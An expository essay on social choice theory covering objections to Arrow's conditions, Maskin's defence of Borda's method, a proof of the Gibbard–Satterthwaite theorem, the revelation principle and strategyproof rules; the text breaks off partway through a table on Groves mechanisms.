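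One reply is that Lewd and Prude have meddlesome preferences, and that the conflict disappears if we exclude these from the domain. Other critics, including Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, argued that Sen had formalized rights badly. A right to read a book is arguably a right to do something, and does not depend on how society ranks the results. This seems to me the better reply for elections and contracts, but it is weaker when a planner ranks states of society.

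Unanimity can also rest on incompatible beliefs. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that society should prefer the duel.

These are good reasons to doubt weak Pareto in particular cases, but giving it up hardly helps anyone who hoped for a democratic rule. Mossel showed that the remaining conditions still allow very little without it. The permitted rule closest to a system of rights always ranks x and y above z and w, lets one person decide between x and y, and lets another decide between z and w. It respects two people's liberties but ignores everyone's preferences about how the two pairs compare.

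### Non-dictatorship

Non-dictatorship gets less attention than the other conditions because hardly anyone wants a dictator, but Arrow's definition of a dictator can include someone with no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. He joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers x to y, his neighbour does too, and their two votes are a majority. Zelig's strict preferences therefore always prevail, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense even though the committee is democratic.

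The example works only because the domain excludes every profile in which Zelig disagrees with both of the others. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator gets their way even against everyone else, so the objection no longer applies. If anything, non-dictatorship is too weak. It permits an oligarchy of two people in a country of millions, whereas most democrats would insist on equal treatment of all voters. Weakening it further would add only rules under which one person always prevails. Such a rule may be fine when a family lets the one member with allergies pick the restaurant.

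### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Most of the controversy concerns independence. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and no reason to expect the new social ranking to resemble the old one. Little's supporters thought that a theory of welfare needs to rank alternatives only for the preferences people actually have. Sen and others replied that this is an objection to linking the results for different profiles, not to considering many profiles, and that anyone who accepts it can drop independence.

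In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, derived impossibility theorems that concern only a single profile. They replaced Arrow's independence condition with a much more questionable assumption: if people's preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, society must treat the two pairs alike. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and we consider moving some money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Their preferences about such a transfer would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so society would have to give the same verdict in both cases. Arrow's condition doesn't require this, because it compares the same two alternatives across different profiles, so a rule can still take account of who is poor.

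Arrow argued for independence using the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, because in the example the set of candidates shrinks while voters' preferences stay the same, whereas independence concerns what happens when preferences change. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later defended Arrow.

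Suppose one voter ranks A, C, D, B and two voters rank B, A, C, D. Borda's method gives four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on, so A has 10 points, B has 9, C has 7 and D has 4. Now suppose C and D die. If the original ranking stands, A wins, but if we count again with only A and B on the ballots, B wins by five points to four. Counting again makes the choice between A and B independent of anyone's opinion of C and D, as Arrow wanted, but the group is then no longer choosing from a single ranking that stays the same whoever is available.

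Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls the requirement of such a ranking "fixity" and traces Arrow's result chiefly to the combination of fixity and independence. Gibbard adds that Arrow's argument for independence undermines any reason for wanting fixity. This looks right, because someone persuaded by the case of the dead candidate has a reason to count again but no obvious reason to insist that the new result match the old ranking. The drawback is that the withdrawal of two losing candidates can change the winner.

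In 1963 Arrow added that we can observe people's preferences only among available alternatives. This might justify ignoring what voters in the 2000 US presidential election thought of Abraham Lincoln. But as Gerry Mackie pointed out, independence also requires that the social ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. Nader was on the ballot, so voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as their opinions of Bush.

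A better argument for independence is that it prevents *spoilers*, losing candidates who change the winner by splitting the vote. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, illustrates this with an example based on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| 40% of voters | 25% of voters | 35% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Rubio | Kasich |
| Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Rubio | Trump | Rubio |

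Under plurality voting Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the middle group moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60%. No voter would have changed whether they prefer Kasich or Trump, so a rule that satisfies independence has to rank those two the same way in both cases.

But independence excludes much more than vote-splitting. In Maskin's next example, 45% of voters initially rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. For every hundred voters, Borda's method gives x 245 points, y 210 and z 145. If the smaller group then switches to x, y, z, y rises to 255 and overtakes x. This violates independence, although z takes no first-place votes from x or y. Maskin argues that the position of z is some evidence of how strongly the smaller group prefers x to y. If we know nothing that distinguishes the three alternatives in advance, we should expect a larger gap between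 x and y when z lies between them, because the gap then runs from the voter's best alternative to the worst.

Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The social ranking of x and y must stay the same if every voter still ranks x and y in the same order, with the same number of alternatives between them. This still excludes plurality voting, since in the example with Trump and Kasich nobody in the middle group puts Rubio between them. It also excludes the usual kinds of runoff. Borda's method satisfies the condition, because a voter's contribution to the difference between two alternatives' scores depends only on how far apart the voter ranks them.

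Maskin then proves that Borda's method is the only rule that meets this condition together with unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and of alternatives, and three further requirements. First, more support must help an alternative. Second, if separate groups all arrive at the same ranking without ties, the top alternative in that ranking must also come first when the groups vote together. Third, the result must not jump when the share of voters holding each ranking changes slightly.

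Suppose, as a special case, that voters have only Condorcet's three rankings: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If a third of voters have each ranking, equal treatment forces a tie between x and y. Voters with the rankings x, y, z and z, x, y all put x immediately above y, so under Maskin's condition only their combined share matters. Thus x ties with y whenever that share is two-thirds, and x beats y whenever it is larger. Borda's method gives the same result, because each of these voters puts x one point ahead of y and each of the others puts y two points ahead of x.

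The requirement about separate groups is essential. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are the shares of voters who rank x one and two places above y, and b₋₁ and b₋₂ are the shares who rank it one and two places below. Borda's method ranks x above y when

(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0.

Maskin reports a rule by Gabriel Gendler that multiplies the first bracket by 6 + b₂ + b₋₁ and the second by 6 + b₁ + b₋₂ before adding them. This rule meets all of Maskin's conditions except the one about separate groups. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs further rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition and are far from Borda's method. This weaker condition therefore allows several rules, and Maskin needs his other conditions to single out Borda's.

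Borda's method is probably the best-known rule that weakening independence allows, but it has drawbacks. In Maskin's example with 45% and 55%, x initially wins even though a majority of voters rank y first. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Borda's critics complained. But keeping independence would mean giving up almost every familiar way of electing one of three or more candidates from ranked ballots.

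Independence is also hard to justify for a planner who cares about fairness. Marc Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires information about how Ann and Bob compare this division with the one in which they swap baskets. Independence forbids using that information to decide whether Bob should give Ann an apple and an orange. Fleurbaey would let the ranking of two options also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as one of the two.

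### Rankings as the only input

All five conditions apply to rules that receive only rankings. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if the rule receives numbers for people's welfare, unless those numbers can be compared between people. Suppose person 1 gets 10 from x and 4 from y, while person 2 gets 3 from x and 5 from y. Adding the numbers puts x ahead, by 13 to 9. But if person 2's scale has no fixed relation to person 1's, we could multiply person 2's numbers by ten, and then y is ahead, by 54 to 40. A rule that uses only meaningful information can't depend on which scale we pick.

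The impossibility disappears if we can compare welfare between people. If we can compare one person's gain with another's loss, we can rank alternatives by total welfare, as utilitarians do. If we can compare only levels of welfare, so that we know who is worse off than whom, we can rank alternatives by how well the worst-off person fares, which is close to a principle of the philosopher John Rawls. Both rules satisfy versions of all of Arrow's conditions.

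The comparisons are hard to obtain. Maskin notes that we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but that we have no similar test of how strongly they prefer it. People would also have a reason to exaggerate the strength of their preferences, even with only two alternatives. These problems are serious for an election but matter less to a health ministry that measures how ill people are, so Sen's way out is more convincing for evaluating policies than for holding elections.

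Grades are another possibility. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade candidates in words and that each candidate receive the median grade. Condorcet's three voters might vote like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | excellent | good | terrible |
| Voter 2 | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Voter 3 | acceptable | poor | excellent |
| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

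The collective ranking is B, A, C, even though two of the three voters prefer A to B. It can't contain a cycle, because the grades come in order. Changing the grades for C doesn't affect the ranking of A and B, so the method satisfies a version of independence that refers to grades.

The method assumes that "good" means the same thing to everyone. Michael Morreau showed that if voters may have very different standards for awarding a grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies. The method therefore relies on a shared language of grades to avoid impossibility, as Sen's approach relies on comparable welfare.

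### Finite electorates

The framework's other assumption is that the number of people is finite. Fishburn's result for infinite electorates depends on choosing in advance which groups are decisive. For any group, either it or the rest of the electorate must be decisive, but not both. A decisive group must remain decisive when people are added to it, the overlap of two decisive groups must be decisive, and no finite group may be decisive. Society ranks x above y when the people who prefer x to y form a decisive group. If society ranks x above y and y above z, the people in both decisive groups prefer x to z, so society's ranking is transitive.

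No single person is decisive, so the rule has no dictator. But this is only a slight escape from Arrow's result, because if we divide the electorate into a million parts, exactly one of them must be decisive. If no part were, then for each part the rest of the electorate would be decisive, and so would the overlap of all those groups, which is empty. Proving that suitable families of groups exist requires the axiom of choice, which provides no way to construct one.

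### What the theorem implies about democracy

According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy, government by the will of the people, is impossible. DBx likewise says Arrow proved that no such will exists, and concludes that the point of democracy is to give each individual a say.

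In 1950 Arrow drew a more guarded conclusion, that if we exclude comparisons of utility between people, the only satisfactory methods of combining a wide range of preferences are imposed or dictatorial. Riker's conclusion also needs the premise that a popular will must satisfy all five conditions, which many critics see no reason to accept. Someone who thinks a people has a common will only when its members broadly agree on what is at issue might reject unrestricted domain, and someone who thinks strong preferences should count for more than weak ones might reject independence.

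Plott's *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory* (1976) surveys the field on the view that social choice theory shares its central moral concerns with democratic theory. Endriss and Schmidtlein quote Plott's description of an axiom as "a type of minimal expectation about system performance". Plott's demand that philosophy give way to impossibility theorems is compatible with Mongin's caution about such results. Plott is right that nobody can consistently hold all five conditions and Arrow's framework. Mongin's caution applies to choosing which of them to abandon, because the proof doesn't guide that choice.

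Arrow later had second thoughts about the framework. In a 2012 interview, he described ballots on which voters rate each candidate as very good, good or bad. He noted that his theorem did not cover such ballots and said, "This changes the nature of voting."

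## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting

Arrow's theorem concerns people's preferences, but a voting rule receives only their ballots, on which voters can misreport those preferences. Ballots with grades have this problem too. In the earlier example where the highest median grade wins, B's grades were "good", "excellent" and "poor", so B's median of "good" beat A's "acceptable". Voter 1 likes A best but honestly graded B "good". If voter 1 writes "terrible" instead, B's median falls to "poor" and A wins.

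A voting rule f is *strategyproof* if no one can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Let R₋ᵢ be the rankings of everyone except person i. Then f is strategyproof if, for every profile, every person i and every false ranking Rᵢ′, the true ranking Rᵢ does not put f(Rᵢ′, R₋ᵢ) above f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ). A rule that fails this test in even one profile is *manipulable*.

Borda's method fails it with only two voters. Suppose that alphabetical order breaks ties:

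| | Both honest | Voter 2 misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| Points | A 5, B 5, C 2 | A 4, B 5, C 3 |
| Winner | A | B |

Voter 2 prefers B to A, and gets B by pretending to like A least.

Plurality voting is also manipulable. In *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, Endriss (2023) gives a simplified version of the 2000 election in Florida, where 49% of voters rank Bush first, 40% rank Gore first, and 11% rank Nader first, Gore second and Bush third. Bush wins, but if the Nader supporters all vote for Gore, Gore wins by 51 to 49. Strategyproofness concerns single voters, and no Nader supporter could change this result alone. But if they switch to Gore one at a time, one of them must tip the result from Bush to Gore. Given everyone else's ballots at that point, that voter gains by misreporting.

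Besides the value of honesty, Endriss mentions the effort voters waste on guessing how others will vote. If many guess wrong, the winner may not represent what the electorate wants at all.

Barbera, Berga and Moreno (2017) note that Arrow mentioned manipulation but did not analyse it. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that it seemed unlikely that any voting procedure was free of manipulation. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, says they proved a similar result, but only for a class of procedures called majority games. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the general result in 1973. The economist Mark Satterthwaite had reached it independently in his doctoral thesis. Eichinger (2009), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, adds that Satterthwaite wrote the version published in 1975 after reading Gibbard's proof.

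The theorem is that **if at least three alternatives can win, every strategyproof voting rule has a dictator**, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. It covers rules that handle every profile of voters' preferences and pick exactly one winner without using chance. The minimum of three matters because a rule that always elects the same candidate is strategyproof, as Shah points out, and so is a rule that holds a majority vote between two fixed candidates and ignores the rest.

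### The proof

The proof follows the plan of Arunava Sen's *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (2001), which proves the theorem for two voters and then adds voters one at a time. The two-voter step below is shorter than Sen's because it uses monotonicity, as does Demuynck's *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2025).

Suppose f is strategyproof and rankings contain no ties. We can ignore alternatives that never win, because moving them in a voter's ranking cannot change the winner. If it did, the voter would rank the old and new winners the same way before and after the move, and so would gain from either the move or its reverse, contradicting strategyproofness. We can therefore assume that every alternative wins in some profile. We also assume that there are at least three alternatives.

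*Monotonicity: if x wins in some profile, and voters then change their rankings without moving anything from below x to above it, x still wins.* To prove this, let the voters change one at a time, and suppose the winner switches from x to y when voter i changes from Rᵢ to Rᵢ′. If Rᵢ put y above x, then voter i could gain by reporting Rᵢ′ when Rᵢ is true. So Rᵢ puts x above y, and therefore Rᵢ′ does too. But then voter i could gain by reporting Rᵢ when Rᵢ′ is true.

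Borda's method fails at this step. B wins when voter 2 ranks the candidates B, C, A. If voter 2 changes to B, A, C, no candidate moves above B, yet A wins.

*If everyone ranks x first, x wins (unanimity).* We know that x wins in some profile. By monotonicity, x still wins if everyone moves it to the top and rearranges the alternatives below it in any way.

*If everyone prefers x to y, y does not win (weak Pareto).* Suppose y did win. If everyone then moved x to the top, no alternative would move from below y to above it, so y would still win. But unanimity requires x to win.

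Suppose there are two voters, and let x and y be any two alternatives. Voter 1 ranks x first and y second, and voter 2 ranks y first and x second. Both prefer x to all the remaining alternatives, so the winner is x or y.

Suppose the winner is x. Now let voter 2 report a ranking with y first and x last. The new winner cannot be y, because voter 2 could then have gained by making this report in the first profile. It also cannot be a third alternative, because both voters prefer y to all of those. So x still wins, even though voter 2 ranks it last. By monotonicity, x wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, whatever voter 2 reports. We say that voter 1 *controls* x.

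If y wins in the first profile instead, the same argument shows that voter 2 controls y. So for any two different alternatives x and y, either voter 1 controls x or voter 2 controls y. They cannot both have control, because voter 1 might rank x first while voter 2 ranks y first.

Suppose voter 1 controls x. Then voter 2 controls no alternative except possibly x. Let z be any other alternative, and let w be different from both x and z. Voter 2 does not control w, so voter 1 must control z. Voter 1 therefore controls every alternative and is a dictator. If voter 1 instead controls no alternative, then voter 2 controls all of them and is the dictator.

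The proof needs a third alternative for the choice of w. If two people vote by majority on x and y, with ties going to x, each of them controls x and neither controls y.

**More voters.** Suppose the theorem holds for n − 1 voters, where n is at least 3, and let f be a strategyproof rule for n voters. Define a rule g for n − 1 voters by giving the first one two identical ballots:

g(R₁, R₃, …, Rₙ) = f(R₁, R₁, R₃, …, Rₙ).

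Unanimity ensures that every alternative can win under g. Voters 3 to n cannot manipulate g, because they could then manipulate f in the same way. The voter with two ballots cannot manipulate g either. Changing both ballots is the same as changing one and then the other, and because f is strategyproof, neither change produces a winner that R₁ ranks above the previous one. So g is strategyproof and has a dictator.

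Suppose first that the dictator of g is voter j, one of voters 3 to n. Let x be j's favourite, and let y be the winner under f when voters 1 and 2 report R₁ and R₂. If voter 1 reported R₂ instead, x would win, because j dictates whenever the first two ballots match. By strategyproofness, R₁ does not rank x above y. Now suppose R₁ is voter 2's true ranking as well. Honest reports then elect x, but if voter 2 reports R₂ instead, y wins, so R₁ does not rank y above x either. Hence x and y are the same alternative, and j is a dictator under f.

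The other possibility is that the voter with two ballots is the dictator of g. Hold the ballots of voters 3 to n fixed. This leaves a strategyproof rule for voters 1 and 2 under which every alternative can win, so one of them dictates. To show that it is always the same one, suppose voter 1 dictates for some ballots of the others and voter 2 dictates for different ones. If the others change from the first set of ballots to the second one at a time, the dictator must change from voter 1 to voter 2 when some voter j changes from Rⱼ to Rⱼ′. Choose x and y so that Rⱼ puts x above y, and let voter 1 rank y first and voter 2 rank x first. If voter j honestly reports Rⱼ, y wins, but reporting Rⱼ′ makes x win. This contradicts strategyproofness, so the same voter always dictates and is the dictator of f.

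As Arunava Sen warns, the induction cannot start from the trivial case of one voter, because the last step uses the result for two.

Sen's two-voter step works even if voters may hold only some of the possible rankings, provided that for every ordered pair of alternatives, at least one permitted ranking puts the first alternative at the top and the other second. With ten alternatives, 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings can satisfy this condition. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015) proves that dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules even after excluding every profile in which all voters agree that one alternative is better than another.

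### The connection with Arrow's theorem

Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem to show that there is a dictator. Vlek outlines the construction, which turns a strategyproof voting rule into a social welfare function. To compare x with y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping their order on each. By weak Pareto one of them wins, and we place the winner above the other in the collective ranking.

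This comparison satisfies weak Pareto. It also satisfies independence, because by monotonicity the order of the alternatives below x and y makes no difference.

It contains no cycles either. Suppose it had a cycle of three alternatives. Move all three to the top of every ballot, again without changing their order. One of them wins, say x, and the cycle puts one of the other two, say z, above x. Move the remaining one down to third place on every ballot. Nothing has moved above x, so x still wins, and the comparison puts x above z, which contradicts the cycle.

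The collective ranking therefore satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. This person is also a dictator for the voting rule. If their favourite were x but y won, y would still win after everyone moved x and y to the top, so the collective ranking would put y above x, which is impossible because its dictator prefers x.

*Arrow’s theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) presents proofs of the two theorems in parallel columns. Both proofs adapt Geanakoplos's method of finding the dictator by changing one ballot at a time. One uses monotonicity where the other uses independence, and Reny concludes that the theorems have identical logical foundations. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a proof with decisive groups that closely follows the standard proof of Arrow's theorem.

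The theorems differ in which rankings the domain must include. Arunava Sen points out that proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that use Arrow's theorem need every ranking, whereas the direct proof needs only a few.

Satterthwaite showed that finding a strategyproof voting rule is equivalent to finding a social welfare function that satisfies Arrow's conditions. According to Eichinger, Satterthwaite saw this equivalence as a new justification for the conditions. It is probably the best argument for Arrow's independence condition when an election must produce a winner from ballots, because it doesn't depend on any view about which alternatives are relevant. But it can persuade only people who insist on strategyproofness in every profile, and it has little force for a planner who doesn't rely on what people choose to report.

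### Strategyproof rankings

When a voting rule produces a ranking instead of a single winner, the definition of strategyproofness must specify how voters compare rankings. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumes that a voter prefers whichever collective ranking disagrees with the voter's own on fewer pairs of alternatives, a number called the *Kemeny distance*. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings.

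In Lederer's example, five voters rank four alternatives:

- Voter 1: A, B, C, D
- Voter 2: C, D, A, B
- Voter 3: D, B, A, C
- Voter 4: B, C, D, A
- Voter 5: A, D, C, B

If voter 4 reports truthfully, Kemeny's rule returns D, A, B, C, which disagrees with voter 4's true ranking on four pairs. If voter 4 reports C, B, D, A instead, the rule returns C, D, A, B, which disagrees with the true ranking on only three.

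Kemeny's rule is strategyproof with up to three alternatives if it breaks ties suitably. Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters alike and respect unanimous preferences between pairs when there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. The paper's abstract states this result for four or more alternatives without qualification. Some restriction on the number of voters is necessary, because the computer search that settled the theorem's smallest cases also found rules that meet all the conditions for four alternatives and three or five voters.

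The result is also weaker than Gibbard and Satterthwaite's because Lederer has to assume equal treatment of voters, whereas they exclude every rule except dictatorship without that assumption. Lederer needs it because Athanasoglou and colleagues had already found strategyproof rules for rankings that respect unanimity and have no dictator.

A second theorem, which Lederer proved by hand, concerns rules that return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences form one. No such rule is strategyproof with four or more alternatives and at least nine voters, except possibly when there are 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters.

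Lederer also measures how much one voter can gain by misreporting, using the *incentive ratio*. This is the largest factor by which a voter can multiply the number of pairs of alternatives on which the result agrees with their true ranking. For Borda's method and similar scoring rules it is infinite, because a voter who disagrees with the result on every pair can sometimes misreport and get a result that agrees with them on at least one. With ten alternatives, the ratio for Kemeny's rule lies between 35 and 45. A rule that orders alternatives by the worst position anyone gives them has a ratio of only 8, but it lets a single hostile voter push any alternative to or near the bottom.

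### How often voters can gain

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that some voter can gain by voting insincerely in some profile. It does not exclude a rule that is manipulable in one profile in a billion, which would be good enough for almost any purpose. Voters also might not take advantage of an opportunity to manipulate, and Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity among the reasons.

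Some voting rules might also deter manipulation by making it hard to work out. Endriss notes that finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. No known method is fast in every case, but an NP-hard problem can still be easy in most cases.

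In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan showed that random lies succeed fairly often when there are three alternatives. Their result covers rules that treat the alternatives alike and differ from every dictatorship in at least a share ε of profiles. Suppose each of n voters has a random ranking, with all six equally likely. If one voter, chosen at random, replaces the true ranking with another random one, the voter gains with probability at least Cε²/n, where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or n. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel then showed that with k alternatives, for k of at least four, at least a share ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) of profiles are manipulable.

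Both results assume equal treatment of alternatives, which many real rules violate when they break ties. Mossel and Miklós Rácz removed this assumption. If a rule for three or more alternatives differs from every strategyproof rule in at least a share ε of profiles, some voter can gain in at least a share

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶)

of them.

The new bound is tiny. The original theorem already guarantees one manipulable profile, which for three alternatives is a share of 1/6ⁿ. If ε is 0.1, that simple bound is stronger than the new one until there are about 400 voters. The new bound matters because it shrinks like a power of n, while 1/6ⁿ shrinks exponentially, so no rule far from the strategyproof ones can make manipulable profiles exponentially rare. This counts against the hope of using hard computations to hide manipulations completely. It is much less informative about actual elections, partly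 because all these results assume that every ranking is equally likely, which is not true of any real electorate.

### Procedures without rankings

The voting rules considered so far take rankings as input. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general theorem about game forms, which rules out doing better with grades, several rounds of voting, or negotiation. A *game form* gives each person i a set Sᵢ of possible strategies and specifies a result g(s₁, …, sₙ) for every combination of strategies. A strategy can be a ballot, or a complete plan for what to do at each stage of a long procedure. A game form doesn't specify anyone's preferences, so it doesn't identify any strategy as the honest one.

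Gibbard therefore stated his condition in terms of dominant strategies instead of honesty. A strategy is *dominant* for someone if, whatever the others do, it leads to a result at least as good for that person as any other strategy would. A game form is *straightforward* if everyone has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are, so nobody needs to guess what others will do. Gibbard proved that **every straightforward game form with at least three possible results has a dictator**, someone who can force any possible result by choosing a suitable strategy.

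We can derive this from the theorem about voting rules. For each person i and each ranking Rᵢ, pick a dominant strategy σᵢ(Rᵢ), and define a voting rule by

v(R₁, …, Rₙ) = g(σ₁(R₁), …, σₙ(Rₙ)).

This rule is strategyproof, since a false report only replaces a dominant strategy with another strategy. Every result x of the game form can also win under v. Suppose everyone ranks x first and starts with strategies that lead to x. If people switch to their dominant strategies one at a time, each switch must leave the person who makes it with a result at least as good as x, which can only be x. So v has at least three possible winners, and therefore a dictator d.

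We still have to show that d can force any result x in the game form itself. Suppose d plays the dominant strategy for a ranking with x first, and the others have strategies that produce some other result y. Now suppose the others all have rankings with y first. As before, they can switch to their dominant strategies without changing the result. But then y wins under v although d ranks x first, which is impossible.

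The theorem covers ballots that grade candidates or give them points out of a hundred. Such ballots can avoid Arrow's conclusion, but with three possible winners and no dictator, some voters' best ballots will depend on how the others vote.

### The revelation principle

The rule v in that proof is a *direct mechanism*, meaning that people simply report their preferences. It then selects the outcome that their dominant strategies would produce in the original game. The same construction works for any mechanism in which people have dominant strategies, whether or not their preferences are unrestricted. This is the *revelation principle*: **whatever a mechanism achieves when people play dominant strategies, a direct mechanism can achieve with honesty as a dominant strategy.** So to prove that no mechanism can achieve something in dominant strategies, it is enough to prove that no direct mechanism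 in which honesty is dominant can achieve it.

A second form of the principle, which Roger Myerson and others developed in the late 1970s, places a weaker requirement on people's strategies. Each person knows their own *type*, meaning their preferences and any other private information, and has beliefs about the types of others. A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each person, covering what they would do for each type they might have. Each person's plan must give them the best expected result if everyone else follows theirs.

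The proof is nearly the same. Let sᵢ(tᵢ) be what person i does in equilibrium when their type is tᵢ, and define the direct mechanism

f(t₁, …, tₙ) = g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)).

Suppose everyone else reports honestly. If person i reports a false type tᵢ′, the result is the same as if i had played sᵢ(tᵢ′) in the original mechanism while everyone else followed their plans. Because those plans were an equilibrium, playing sᵢ(tᵢ′) is no better for i on average than playing sᵢ(tᵢ). So honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism.

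In one sealed-bid auction, two bidders each value a painting at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and the winner pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. The direct mechanism asks the bidders for their values and uses half of each reported value as that bidder's bid. If the other bidder reports honestly, someone who values the painting at v and reports r wins with probability r and gains v − r/2 on winning. Their expected gain, r(v − r/2), is largest when r = v, so honest reporting is their best response.

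Honest reporting is only an equilibrium here, and it depends on what the bidders believe. If a bidder who valued the painting at 0.8 learned that the other bidder had reported 0.2, they would do better to report 0.21.

The revelation principle guarantees only that one equilibrium is preserved. A direct mechanism may also have equilibria in which people lie and the results are worse, so the principle is more useful for proving that something is impossible than for designing a real auction.

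### Single-peaked preferences

Voters whose preferences are all single-peaked along a known line can let the median voter's favourite win. Suppose three people are choosing a legal drinking age and their favourites are 16, 18 and 21. If they took the average of their answers, the third person could get 21 by answering 29. If they take the median instead, the result is 18, and the third person cannot raise it, because any answer above 18 leaves it unchanged and any answer below 18 lowers it.

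The argument is the same for any odd number of voters. A voter whose favourite lies to the right of the median changes nothing by reporting a favourite further right. Reporting one to the left of the median either changes nothing or moves the winner further from their own favourite. The median voter's favourite already wins.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the domain is too small. If the options are cold, warm and hot porridge, nobody with single-peaked preferences can rank cold first and hot second, so the domain lacks one of the rankings that Arunava Sen's proof needs. In 1980 Moulin showed that a rule that uses only voters' favourite points and treats voters alike is strategyproof exactly when it picks the median of those points and a set of fixed phantom points. A group can place the phantoms to favour one end of the line or the status quo. So there are many strategyproof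 rules, at least for questions such as setting an age or a tax rate, but they are much less useful for choosing between candidates who differ in several respects.

### Ties and lotteries

Rules that may return several tied winners do not avoid the problem. Endriss describes a theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz about optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each can be the only winner. If neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying, there is at least one voter whose favourite is always among the winners. This is much weaker than a dictatorship. The rule that returns every voter's favourite meets the conditions and gives all voters this privilege, but in a large electorate it may eliminate hardly any alternatives.

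A group that has to act must then break the tie, perhaps by drawing lots. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn each profile of strict rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities underlie it.

Some voting rules that use chance give voters no reason to misreport their preferences. One elects the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you want your true favourite at the top. Another draws two alternatives at random and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority. A false ranking can then change the result only by making you vote for the one you like less.

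Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of two kinds of rule: those in which only one voter's ballot counts, and those in which only two fixed alternatives can win. The 1973 result for voting rules follows from this. A rule that doesn't use chance gives each alternative a probability of 0 or 1. A mixture can do that only if all its parts agree, so the rule must be one of the two kinds.

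Drawing two alternatives can produce a winner that everyone likes less than some other alternative. If everyone ranks A, B, C, for example, B wins whenever the draw leaves out A. If we rule out such winners, then with three or more alternatives only *random dictatorships* remain, in which each voter has a fixed chance of becoming the dictator. If all voters have the same chance, this is the same as drawing a ballot at random.

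Random dictatorship is fair in one sense, since 30% of the voters can give their favourite a 30% chance. But it can produce a lottery that every voter likes less than another option. Suppose there are two voters, one ranking A, B, C and the other C, B, A, and each assigns a utility of 1 to their first choice, 0.9 to B and 0 to their last. Drawing a ballot at random gives A and C equal chances, so each voter's expected utility is 0.5, while choosing B would give them both 0.9. Gibbard showed that the only strategyproof rules that never choose a lottery when everyone would prefer another are ordinary dictatorships.

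Gibbard called all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. That judgment seems right for choosing a government, since a fringe party with 1% of the vote would have a 1% chance of power. It is too harsh for friends who watch a film together every week, because drawing a name each time lets everyone choose in turn, more or less.

### Payments

If people can pay or receive money, a rule can be strategyproof without chance or a dictator. Suppose each person i values each alternative x at some amount of money vᵢ(x) and wants to maximize this value minus whatever they pay. A *Groves mechanism*, named after the economist Theodore Groves, asks everyone for their values and chooses the alternative with the highest total. In the best-known version, each person then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. Here three neighbours choose what to build:

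| | Park | Library | Pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
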